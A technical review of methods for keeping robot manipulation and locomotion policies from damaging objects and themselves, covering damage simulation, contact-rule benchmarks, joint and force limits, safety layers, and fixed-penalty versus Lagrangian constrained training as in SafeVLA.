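The cereal-box policy uses flow matching to refine random noise in 16 passes into a sequence of eight actions, so different noise leads to different movements. Balaji and colleagues kept this policy frozen and trained a small additional network to choose the distribution the noise is drawn from. The reward was 1 when the box stood fully inside the shelf and the gripper had let go, and the damage penalty ranged from −1 to 0. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%, while the overall completion reward stayed about the same.

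That still leaves two thirds of the episodes unsafe or unfinished. One reason may be that steering can only select from movements the frozen policy can produce. Balaji and colleagues deliberately started from their least safe policy, which imitated demonstrations by people who saw no health readings. If they ran 30 test episodes per policy, as in their imitation experiments, safe completions rose from 4 to 10, and some of that increase could be luck.

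The gain was much larger, from 20% to 100%, for moving a cup of water near electrical equipment. The starting policy had been trained to imitate 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe, and already completed the task every time. Here PPO changed the policy's own weights over 30,000 simulation steps. The reward increased as the cup got closer to its goal, with a bonus of 300 for reaching it. If any tracked entity's health reached 0, the policy received a large penalty and the episode ended.

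This is a much easier problem than the household tasks in the SafeVLA experiments. The policy controls only the gripper's movement in three dimensions, with the fingers permanently closed. It observes the position and orientation of the gripper and the cup, and uses no camera. It doesn't observe the electrical equipment, so it can avoid hitting the equipment only if the equipment stays in roughly the same place between episodes.

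Both comparisons are between a policy before and after fine-tuning. A policy fine-tuned for the same time on the task reward alone would be a better comparison, because further training can by itself change the amount of damage, as FLaRe's mixed results show. Only one experiment includes a control trained on the task reward alone, and it trained the policy from scratch, without fine-tuning, to place a plate on a counter. With the task reward alone, the policy learned to drop the plate, the quickest way to reduce the distance to the target, and almost none of its completions were safe. With a damage penalty of weight 2, safe completion exceeded 80%. This is good evidence that the damage signal can change what a policy learns, at least in a task with an obvious shortcut.

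### GR00T without fine-tuning

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, without training it further on their tasks. In this test, a completion counted as safe only if it caused no damage. The last column comes from their task list, matched to the tested actions as closely as possible.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health | Expected damage to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
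| Attach camera to tripod | 8% | 4% | 71.25 | Camera |
| Open microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% | 33.55 | Door or robot |
| Pick up scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% | 85 | Robot |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 | Robot |
| Open door (RoboCasa) | 92% | 32% | 50.73 | Door or robot |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% | 41.48 | Microwave or robot |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.28 | Item or robot |
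| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2192 | Knob or robot |

GR00T opened the microwave door in 92% of episodes, but did so without damage in only 4%. Across the four RoboCasa tasks, it succeeded in 73% of episodes and succeeded safely in 18%. Another VLA, π0, succeeded in 17.5% of episodes, none of them safely.

The average health for the stove is probably 21.92, since the 8% of episodes without damage would alone bring the average to at least 8. The text gives 30 episodes per task, but every percentage for GR00T is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 episodes and not 30. With 25 episodes, the 4% for the microwave door would be a single episode.

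The results in OopsieVerse don't separate damage to the robot from damage to objects, but in some tasks it is fairly clear which was damaged. When the robot ignites wood, only the robot can lose health, so all the damage is to the robot, and no completion was safe. The scrubbing brush is set to be nearly indestructible, so damage in that task is probably to the robot. Only the robot can lose health when wiping a countertop, and a policy that imitated a mixed set of demonstrations completed this task every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe. The gap between completion and safe completion therefore comes partly from broken glass and partly from robots damaging themselves by pressing too hard or getting too hot.

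### Transfer to a real arm

For the hardware test, Balaji and colleagues used imitation learning and filtered the training data by object health. People steered a simulated robot through each task. In half of the episodes, they saw a health bar for each object, and damaged objects turned red. Balaji and colleagues then discarded every episode in which any object's health fell below 95 and trained a policy on the rest. They compared this policy with one trained only on the episodes without health bars.

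Both policies ran on a Franka Panda, a common research arm. Each method had ten trials on each of two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water.

| | Trained without health information | Trained on filtered episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behavior | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behavior fell from 15 of 20 trials to 3 of 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On their project page, Balaji and colleagues say the filtered policy pours water farther from the laptop. They also say it makes room on the shelf by pushing aside the box of crackers instead of the glass bottles, a distinction that a displacement cost can't teach.

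Filtering may not be the only reason the policy trained on the filtered set did better. That set also included demonstrations by people who could see the health bars and therefore steered more carefully, while the other policy's training set had none of these. Both policies also received the objects' positions as numbers, so the test provides little evidence about policies that have to find a laptop in a camera image.

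In the tests on the real robot, the experimenters recorded what they could see, such as toppled bottles, spills on the laptop and unsafe contact, because a real robot has no health value to read. They did not measure damage to the arm, so wear in the joints would have gone unnoticed.

### Hand-set parameters and approximate physics

DamageSim's results depend on four hand-set mechanical parameters per object, plus others for heat and water. Balaji and colleagues describe the damage models as approximations and recommend starting from the values for a similar object and adjusting them. The policy that pushed the crackers aside could learn to do so only because someone had set the crackers' threshold at 200 and the beer bottle's at 15.

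The formula doesn't account for duration, so if a simulator takes twice as many steps per second, the same push does twice the damage. Taken literally, the formula also counts the force with which a table holds an object up. With the default parameters ($\alpha = \beta = 1$ and a threshold of 30), anything heavier than about 3 kg would lose health while resting on a table, unless the software excludes such forces.

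Park, In and colleagues (2026) object mainly to damage criteria that people annotate by hand and to verdicts that ignore where the gripper holds the object. In *ManiPhysicsBench*, they instead take material properties from published measurements. After each episode, a physics solver rebuilds every grasp from its contact points and direction and finds the smallest force that would crack or permanently deform the object when held that way. The grasp counts as damaging if the recorded force was higher. In a check against real half-shells, their eggshell model predicted the breaking loads to within 8 to 21%.

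In SimplerEnv, one of two simulated benchmarks that Park and colleagues used, ten publicly available policies completed 48.3% of the tasks, but only 13.5% without damaging the object. For eggs, the figures were 45.0% and 0.8%. The policies mostly commanded the gripper to open or close fully regardless of the object, which is consistent with training data that often label the gripper only as open or closed. When Park and colleagues retrained one policy with closing targets suited to each object, the share of tasks completed without damage rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but the total share completed fell from 70.8% to 38.9%.

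For constrained fine-tuning, this method could supply better thresholds only for the part of the object cost that comes from gripping. It doesn't assess damage to the robot, or drops and impacts, which are how a household robot would break most things it isn't holding. Park and colleagues also say their predictions still need testing on real robots.

Balaji and colleagues hope that language and vision-language models can take over setting parameters. Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour tried something similar in *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*. They showed several models 100 images of an object or substance about to collide with a robot and asked for two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the risk to the robot and one for the risk to the object. The ratings were plausible across eight categories of objects, though they varied between models. Such ratings are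 much cruder than a threshold in newtons, but they keep the two kinds of damage separate and might be good enough to catch a badly wrong parameter.

### Contact rules in LIBERO-Safety

Most safety benchmarks check for forbidden contacts rather than estimating damage. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that works at a table, sometimes close to simulated human hands. Each task has a list of conditions that the simulator checks at every step. One type forbids the robot from touching a named object, such as a perfume bottle. Another forbids contact between two objects, such as that bottle and a bowl the robot is carrying. A third limits how hard the gripper may press on something, which in the paper's example is a human hand.

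LIBERO-Safety has a yes-or-no version of the object cost and no robot cost, because none of its rules measures damage to the robot. Contact between the arm and the perfume bottle is a violation because the bottle is fragile. If the arm hits something that isn't on the list, no rule applies.

The first violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so the success rate includes only safe successes and is easy to interpret. But the benchmark can't count unsafe successes, because the episode ends before the robot can complete the task. A light touch on the bottle also ends the episode, just as a violent sweep does. This would be a harsh training signal, because a policy that touches something early in every episode would never practice the rest of the task.

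Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations that a motion planner generated and people screened. The best, π0.5, completed 58.0% of the easiest tasks with obstacles on the table, and collisions ended only 2.7% of its episodes. In the other 39% or so, it failed without hitting anything, for example because it stopped short of an obstacle, wavered until time ran out or went for the wrong object.

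The choice of demonstrations made a large difference. Without any fine-tuning on the benchmark, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes under the same rules. Fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles reduced this only to 60.3%. In the harder task of reaching around a hand that holds an unfamiliar object, the policy collided in 10.0% of episodes after training on the full set of safe demonstrations, and in 12.7% after training on a tenth as many per task. Training on safe demonstrations can prevent many collisions before reinforcement learning begins, so a constrained method's gains mean little unless it starts from a policy trained this way.

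## Force, torque and joint limits that protect the robot

A robot can damage itself without touching anything around it. If an arm drives a joint into its end stop or folds into its own base, SafeVLA's robot cost stays at 0 because it counts only contact with listed objects in the room. Engineers limit each joint's position, speed and torque (the turning force at the joint) to guard against this kind of damage.

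Damage to a robot can build up gradually or happen at once. The bicycle robot in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) shuts down if it exceeds its electrical current limit, whereas landing too fast can fracture a part immediately. Its training therefore includes limits on landing speed, joint position, motor torque and wheel speed. Self-collision is harder to express as a limit on one joint, because the parts moved by two joints can hit each other even when both joints are within range. The jumping robot in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has legs built as linkages, which need an extra limit on the sum of two joint angles.

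Contact puts further loads on the joints and the wrist. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) explains that most VLAs specify where the hand should go but not how firmly the controller should hold it there. When the hand is against a surface, a small position error can then produce enough force to damage the robot or whatever it touches.

### Three formulas for one joint

Let $\tau_t$ be the torque at a joint in step $t$ and $\tau_{\max}$ its limit. An indicator cost records only whether the torque is over the limit:

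$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\tau_t| > \tau_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An excess cost records by how much:

$$c_t = \max(|\tau_t| - \tau_{\max},\ 0).$$

A probability constraint limits how often it happens:

$$P(|\tau_t| > \tau_{\max}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Averaging the indicator over many steps gives an estimate of the probability, so no separate measurement is needed. The same formulas work for speed, joint position (with an upper and a lower limit), and force at the wrist.

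Suppose a joint's torque limit is 10 newton-metres, the value the low-gravity robot uses for walking, and an episode lasts 100 time steps. One policy slightly exceeds the limit for ten time steps, and another far exceeds it for one.

| | Ten steps at 11 N m | One step at 30 N m |
|---|---|---|
| Total indicator cost | 10 | 1 |
| Total excess | 10 | 20 |
| Total squared excess | 10 | 400 |
| Share of steps over the limit | 10% | 1% |

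With $\varepsilon$ at 2.5%, the probability constraint allows the policy with the severe spike and forbids the one with the mild overload. The excess cost ranks the two policies in the opposite order, and squaring it widens the gap. The indicator is a reasonable choice for a motor that slowly overheats, but a poor one for a gear tooth that might snap.

A motor controller can also limit torque without a cost term, by clipping commands that exceed the limit. The low-gravity robot's simulator caps torque at 10 newton-metres for walking and 12 for turning in flight. During turning, it also allows only braking torques once a joint exceeds a safe speed. *ADEPT* (2026) similarly protects an arm with a sixteen-joint hand. It uses a repelling term that grows steeply as a joint approaches its end stop, and it caps acceleration at between 7.5 and 20 radians per second squared in the arm and at 22.5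 in the hand.

Torque caps can't limit the force of a collision, which depends on what the robot hits and how fast. They can also leave a robot too weak to finish a movement it has started. A cost on torque encourages the policy to choose movements that need less of it.

### Eleven limits on a walking robot

The early work on enforcing many limits at once was done on legged robots, which fall over and strain their joints more readily than wheeled household robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies under eleven constraints, more than they had found in any earlier work.

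Six of the eleven constraints are probability constraints. They cover joint position, joint speed, joint torque, contact by any part other than the feet, the height and tilt of the body, and the timing of the steps. The other five limit average quantities, such as how fast a foot slides while it is on the ground. Only the first four probability constraints directly protect hardware, and the contact constraint includes self-collision. Most of the rest shape how the robot walks. Kim, Oh and colleagues wanted to avoid months of adjusting reward weights, and they needed only three reward terms, compared with twelve in the reward-only version they tested.

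Position, speed and torque each have a separate cost, to which every joint outside its range adds $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of joints. Each cost must average at most 0.025 per step. A four-legged robot with twelve joints can therefore satisfy the torque constraint while one knee is overloaded 30% of the time, provided the other joints never are. Adding robot and object costs together causes the same problem on a larger scale, because a low cost for one can offset a high cost for the other without reducing the damage. Separate limits for every joint would avoid the problem here, but would turn three constraints into 36.

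A separate critic for each constraint would also make training expensive. Kim, Oh and colleagues instead used one network with a separate output for each cost. They combined the costs with the reward through a logarithmic barrier:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\left(d_k - J_{c_k}(\pi)\right).$$

Here $t$ is a fixed setting, not a time step, and $d_k$ is the limit on the discounted total cost. This limit equals the limit per step divided by $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.025 per step becomes 2.5. The logarithm hardly matters while a cost is far below its limit, but it falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. An untrained policy's costs usually start above some of the limits, where the logarithm is undefined. The method therefore raises each violated limit to slightly above the current cost and lowers it again as the policy improves.

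The limits have physical units, which makes them easier to choose than reward weights, but the barrier still needs tuning. With the barrier parameter $t$ at 10, the joint-position cost of the simulated robot Raibo ended at 0.004, far below its limit. With $t$ at 1,000, it ended at 0.023, and unwanted body motion was 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

In simulation, six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas satisfied the constraints. On hardware, the team recorded about 25 minutes of Raibo walking outdoors and measured the three costs available from its sensors.

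| Cost | Limit | Simulation | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Even if all the torque violations had occurred in one joint, that joint would have been over its limit only 2.4% of the time. The result is more impressive because the policy on the real robot learned to satisfy the constraints only indirectly, by imitating a constrained policy that had access to simulation-only information, such as ground friction. However, the sensor data don't show how large the violations were, or whether the constraints reduced wear compared with a policy trained on reward alone.

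### Cutting off future reward

Several later projects avoid cost critics by using a method from *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations". Whenever the robot exceeds a limit, the method reduces all the reward it can still earn in the episode, as if the episode might have ended there. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, give the probability of ending in step $t$ as

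$$\delta_t = \max_i\ p_i \min\left(\frac{c^+_{i,t}}{c^{\max}_i},\ 1\right),$$

where $c^+_{i,t}$ is the excess over limit $i$, $c^{\max}_i$ is a running estimate of the largest excess seen in training, and $p_i$ is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The reward in each step is multiplied by $1-\delta$ for that step and every earlier one.

In the torque example, suppose $p$ is 0.5 and the largest excess so far is 20 newton-metres. Each step at 11 newton-metres then has a $\delta$ of 0.025, so after ten of them the robot can still earn 78% of its later reward. The single step at 30 newton-metres has a $\delta$ of 0.5, so after it the robot can earn only half of its later reward. The method works with ordinary PPO because it changes only the reward and the termination signal.

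Setting $p$ to 1 makes a limit hard, so the policy gets no reward after a violation. In the *CaT* experiments, a walking policy trained with only hard limits failed to learn because strict enforcement prevented exploration. The version that mixed hard and soft limits earned more reward than N-P3O, another constrained method, and kept to its torque limits better.

The lunar robot has four legs and an arm, with a single policy controlling all 18 joints. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier design with soft limits on joint position, speed and torque, and a hard limit on the impact force of the feet, because a hard landing could damage the legs or, in lunar gravity, send the robot floating upward. In the 2026 version, the constrained policy spent up to ten times less time violating soft limits than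 an unconstrained policy, and it broke no hard limits. The gripper came within 3.22 cm of its target on average. All of this was in simulation, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes a policy trained with the same method that transferred directly from simulation to Bolt, a real two-legged robot.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues call soft limits strong preferences, not guarantees, since a policy will keep violating one if the extra reward is worth it. They also point out that the formula counts only the worst violation in each step. This would be awkward for a household robot with separate costs for damage to objects and damage to itself. If an arm joint were already at its worst overload and both costs had the same $p$, knocking over a vase in that step would not change the reward.

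In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a model-based controller between a six-legged robot's policy and its motors. The controller applied hard and soft limits, including limits against joint collisions and excessive torque. The robot walked on snowy slopes and stairs.

### A safety layer for air hockey

A joint's position limits don't depend on the room, so software can check every command against them. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (March 2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues applied this idea to Octo, a general-purpose robot policy. They fine-tuned Octo by imitation to hit a puck in air hockey and passed its actions through a safety layer called ATACOM.

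The robot had to keep its mallet on the table surface, keep the rest of its arm off the table and stay within its joint limits. In a follow-up paper, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, write the corrected action as

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a_{\text{policy}}.$$

The matrix $B(s)$ converts the policy's action into a movement that respects the constraints in the current state $s$. If the policy's action would move the mallet forward at 1 metre per second and down into the table at 0.2, the forward motion remains and the downward motion is removed, because the permitted directions all lie along the table. If a disturbance has lifted the mallet off the surface, $a_{\text{err}}$ brings it back. $a_{\text{drift}}$ compensates for motion that would happen without any command. The layer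 can recalculate the correction about 60 times a second, while a large policy might supply new actions only 15 times a second.

In the March study, the layer prevented collisions with the surroundings that occurred without it. The follow-up measured the largest violation over 500 simulated episodes at several stages of fine-tuning. Octo scored more goals as fine-tuning by imitation progressed, with or without the layer, but it still broke the limits at every stage when it acted alone. It stayed within them when the layer was active.

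Tölle and colleagues also tested the layer on a real Franka arm with the VLA π0, which they had fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations of putting fruit and balls into a box. Without the layer, π0 frequently hit the table in the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles in the two harder ones. Adding the layer made every run safe. The success rate rose in the easiest task, because staying clear of the table allowed a better grasp, but fell in the harder ones. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average, up from 23.

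The layer's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the constraints it receives. It needs a model of the robot and an exact formula for each constraint. These are easy to provide for joint limits but not for obstacles, which the researchers enclosed in boxes drawn by hand. A misplaced box would leave part of a vase unprotected. For joint position limits, a layer like this seems a better choice than a cost, because it checks every movement while a cost limit only controls an average.

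### When the task requires contact

A rule against all contact would prevent a robot from wiping a whiteboard. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines contact-rich tasks as those that require extended and changing contact, such as inserting a peg, cutting vegetables or pushing a box. It recommends limits on contact force, how quickly that force rises and its total effect over time, with separate limits for fragile areas.

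Even contact away from the gripper can be intentional. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) describes a robot that touches things with other parts of its arm while the gripper does something else. Across four real tasks, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 33% for the best alternative tested. It plans where to make contact but not how hard to push, so it can press too hard.

One way to control the force is to change the arm's stiffness. Many controllers behave like a spring between the hand's actual position $x$ and its commanded position $x_d$, so that a hand pressing steadily on a surface exerts a force of roughly

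$$F = K(x_d - x).$$

If the commanded position is 3 cm beyond a wall and the stiffness $K$ is 1,000 newtons per metre, the hand pushes with 30 newtons. At a fifth of that stiffness, it pushes with 6 newtons. But an arm that is always soft is inaccurate when it moves through free space. Kim, Ha and colleagues give the example of cleaning a whiteboard, where the arm should be stiff along the board to follow its path and soft towards the board to limit the pressure. Their VLA learns both the stiffness and how far behind the surface to aim.

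*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds stiffness control to existing VLAs. A second model uses the scene, the instruction and the measured forces to classify the robot as moving freely, approaching, in contact or withdrawing, and outputs a stiffness for each direction. The controller multiplies these stiffnesses by a factor that falls from 1 to as low as 0.2 when forces become too high. It checks the forces 1,000 times a second, so it can react long before the slower model's next output.

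The tests covered three vision-language-action models on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and closing a drawer, with a force limit of 30 newtons at the robot's wrist. Three consecutive readings above the limit ended a trial and counted as a failure. The adaptor raised the average success rate from 9.86% to 17.29%. The highest success rate for any model on any task rose from 54% to 76%, and some tasks that had always failed without the adaptor sometimes succeeded with it.

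More than four fifths of the trials still failed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say that force violations became much rarer and that the remaining failures were mostly slips and small misalignments, but they don't give a count of violations. A count would be useful because success could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the limit, such as a softer arm sliding into a hole more easily. The three-reading rule, meant to ignore sensor noise, would also miss a hard knock that lasted only two readings.

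The force stayed within its limit when a real Franka arm wiped a whiteboard and pushed a 3 kg box. The published force curves for these tests cover only runs with the adaptor, so they are not evidence of how often the VLA would have exceeded the limit without it.

Force measurements can also improve a policy without limiting how hard the robot pushes. *ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a real robot to correct a VLA's movements, with force readings from the wrist as an input. This raised success rates over imitation alone at inserting a plug, placing a ring on a peg and wiping a whiteboard. But the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so a successful insertion earned the same reward however hard the robot pushed.

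Adding a constraint does not automatically solve this. *ContactRL* (2025) compares methods on a simulated task in which a robot must touch a person's hand. The method developed for the task succeeded in 87.17% of episodes, compared with 33.33% for Constrained Policy Optimization and 55.60% for a method with adjustable Lagrange multipliers. All three received force readings. The two constrained methods may have done worse because a policy can most easily keep the force low by staying away from the hand.

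### One force limit for the wrist and the object

A force limit that protects the wrist can still let the robot crush what it is holding. When two fingers squeeze a 60-gram egg with 10 newtons each, the forces cancel at the wrist, which carries only the egg's weight, about 0.6 newtons. Squeezing several times as hard would still not trigger a 30-newton wrist limit.

The same limit can be wrong for pushing too. In the health-based damage model of Balaji and colleagues, a load of 30 leaves the robot unharmed but destroys a wineglass. Lowering the limit to protect the glass might leave the robot unable to open a stiff drawer. It makes more sense to protect the robot with limits on joint torque and wrist force, and the object with limits on grip and contact force that vary by object.

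A policy can learn to work with a changing force limit. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) trained such a policy for a simulated Franka arm that pushes a peg 30 mm into a tilted hole. The policy receives the force limit for each attempt as an input, and during training the limit ranged from 6.5 to 9 newtons. The reward includes a penalty with a fixed weight, which starts slightly below the limit and grows with the square of the excess.

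The policy completed 85.8% of insertions within the force limit, averaged over five training runs, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed gain, the setting that determines its stiffness. The policy also changed its insertion speed when the limit changed, unlike an otherwise identical policy that was not given the limit. Because the policy's controller corrects any requested gain outside the permitted range, He and Deng could guarantee that the gain stayed in that range, but not that the force stayed within its limit, since force also depends on friction and alignment.

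The limit covers only the force between the peg and the hole along the direction of insertion. It leaves out grip force and any sideways force, which can be large in a tilted hole. An attempt could therefore stay within the limit even if the peg cracks in the gripper or a sideways force overloads the wrist.

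## Combining two costs with the task reward

The simplest way to make training respond to both costs is to subtract them from the reward, each with its own fixed weight:

$$r'_t = r_t - w_{\text{object}}\,c^{\text{object}}_t - w_{\text{robot}}\,c^{\text{robot}}_t.$$

This is easy to add to PPO because the rest of the training stays the same. Choosing the weights is harder. Suppose a robot could fetch a mug in one of four ways, or not move at all. The numbers in this table are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

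| Policy | Success rate | Object cost | Robot cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path | 0.80 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Keeps near the walls, away from tables | 0.75 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Keeps near the tables, away from walls | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Goes slowly around everything | 0.60 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy's score is its success rate minus its weighted costs, and the best policy changes with the weights.

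| Object weight | Robot weight | Best policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Shortest path | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Near the tables | 0.722 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | Near the walls | 0.705 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | Slowly around everything | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | Stands still | 0 |

Equal weights of 0.01 mostly protect the robot because the robot cost is so much larger than the object cost. The best policy under these weights has a tenth of the shortest path's robot cost but four fifths of its object cost. The slow policy, which protects both, is best only if the object weight is above about 0.21 and the robot weight is above about 0.012. A developer cannot know these thresholds before training.

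If the penalty weights are too high, standing still becomes the best policy. *SafeVLA*'s fixed-penalty baseline used a weight of 1, although completing a task adds at most 1 to the reward. The robot didn't learn to stand still. On the object-finding task, it succeeded in 75% of episodes with an average total cost of about 4.8, so its undiscounted score was worse than that of a robot that never moved. Fine-tuning gradually changes a policy that already moves, so it can easily miss a better policy that behaves very differently. The result for one weight is weak evidence about fixed penalties in general. Hu and colleagues, for example, lost almost no success with a penalty of 0.5 per collision.

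Even a thorough search for weights may not produce the desired cost. With an object weight of 0, the best policy in the example switches from the shortest path to the route near the tables when the robot weight passes 0.0028. The robot cost then drops from 20 to 2, and no weight makes a policy with a cost of 11 the only best choice. But a robot that tossed a coin before each episode to choose between the two routes would have a robot cost of 11 and a success rate of 0.775. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) cites the general result that the best policy under several limits may have to act at random.

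*SafeDojo* (2026) raises the more practical objection that a fixed penalty doesn't enforce a limit. If breaking a vase saves enough time, a policy that breaks vases can still have the highest score.

### One multiplier for each cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed weights with multipliers that change during training. It combines the reward, the two costs and their limits in one expression:

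$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda_{\text{object}}\left(J_{\text{object}}(\pi) - b_{\text{object}}\right) - \lambda_{\text{robot}}\left(J_{\text{robot}}(\pi) - b_{\text{robot}}\right).$$

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses multipliers of 0 or more to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy meets both limits, neither bracket is positive, so the opponent can do no better than set both multipliers to 0, which leaves $L$ equal to the expected reward. If the policy exceeds a limit, the opponent can raise that multiplier without end and push $L$ towards minus infinity. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet both limits:

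$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda).$$

This is the same problem as the CMDP, but in a form that an algorithm can solve by taking turns. While the multipliers stay fixed, the limits are constants and don't affect which policy is best. The policy then only has to maximise reward minus weighted costs, which is exactly the fixed-penalty problem with the multipliers as weights. While the policy stays fixed, the way to reduce $L$ is to move each multiplier in proportion to how far its cost is above or below the limit:

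$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + \alpha\,(J_i(\pi) - b_i)\right).$$

Here $i$ is either the object or the robot, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. In each round, the algorithm collects episodes, measures the two average costs, adjusts the two multipliers and then updates the policy. If the robot hits too many walls but moves few objects, the robot multiplier rises and the object multiplier falls.

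If training converges, each multiplier ends either at 0, because its limit makes no difference, or at a value that keeps its cost at the limit. That value is the rate at which reward falls as the limit is lowered. In the coin-toss example, the final robot multiplier would be 0.0028, so lowering the robot limit from 11 to 10 would reduce the success rate by 0.0028.

PPO needs only a new advantage that combines the reward advantage with the two cost advantages:

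$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A^{r} - \lambda_{\text{object}}\hat A^{\text{object}} - \lambda_{\text{robot}}\hat A^{\text{robot}}}{1 + \lambda_{\text{object}} + \lambda_{\text{robot}}}.$$

The division keeps the updates from growing as the multipliers rise.

### SafeVLA's update rule

Zhang and colleagues printed their training algorithm in an appendix to the first version of *SafeVLA*, adapting it from Safe-RLHF, a method for language models. It begins by adding the two costs at every time step:

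$$c_t = c^{\text{object}}_t + c^{\text{robot}}_t.$$

The algorithm then estimates one advantage $\hat A^r$ for the reward and one advantage $\hat A^c$ for the summed cost. It puts each into its own clipped PPO loss, using the probability ratio $\rho_t$ and a clip range $\epsilon$ of 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A^r_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^r_t\right)\right],$$

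$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A^c_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^c_t\right)\right].$$

The policy update reduces a weighted combination of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left[\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\right].$$

Reducing $\mathcal{L}_R$ makes rewarding actions more likely. The minus sign before $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C$ has the opposite effect on costly actions. After the division, the reward has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the weights always add up to 1. Finally, the multiplier changes according to the average total cost $J_C$:

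$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - b).$$

The revised version gives a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. The following example uses these values, SafeVLA's limit of about 2.32 for finding objects, and invented average costs to show how four updates might go.

| Update | Average cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier | Weight of reward | Weight of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
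| 1 | 12.32 | 10 | 0.351 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 7.32 | 5 | 0.526 | 66% | 34% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 1 | 0.561 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 1.32 | −1 | 0.526 | 66% | 34% |

After the fourth update, the cost is well below the limit but the multiplier has hardly fallen. If the cost stayed at 1.32, the multiplier would take another 15 updates to return to 0. A multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it responds late both when the cost rises and when it falls. This can make the cost swing above and below its limit.

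Real training is much slower than in the table. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,096 steps of experience per update, and the cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps, or roughly 250 updates. The success rate rose quickly in this period and more slowly afterwards, while the multiplier took longer to settle.

The printed multiplier update needs a floor at 0. Without one, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a cost of 1.32 would give −0.034, and the policy would earn a small bonus for causing harm. The problem statement requires multipliers of at least 0, and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes the floor. In one formula, the first version also mistakenly adds the limit $b_i$ to the expected cost and requires the sum to be at most 0, which no policy could achieve with a positive limit. The multiplier update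 correctly subtracts the limit.

Adjustable multipliers still need some tuning. According to OmniSafe's guide, a starting value or learning rate that is too high leads to low reward, and one that is too low leads to violations. Tuning them is easier than choosing the weights directly, because the developer can state the limit in terms of harm and check whether the policy meets it.

In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with several fixed penalties. The fixed penalties that kept the cost within the limit all had lower success rates than the multiplier. In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value would make the same policy optimal, so the benefit must come from finding that value automatically or from the way the multiplier changes during training.

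### One limit for both costs

SafeVLA's formal problem has a separate limit $b_i$ and multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each cost, but the printed algorithm uses a single limit $b$ and a single multiplier $\lambda$ for the sum of the costs. Zhang and colleagues thus define and measure damage to objects and damage to the robot separately, but add the two costs together before the policy learns from them.

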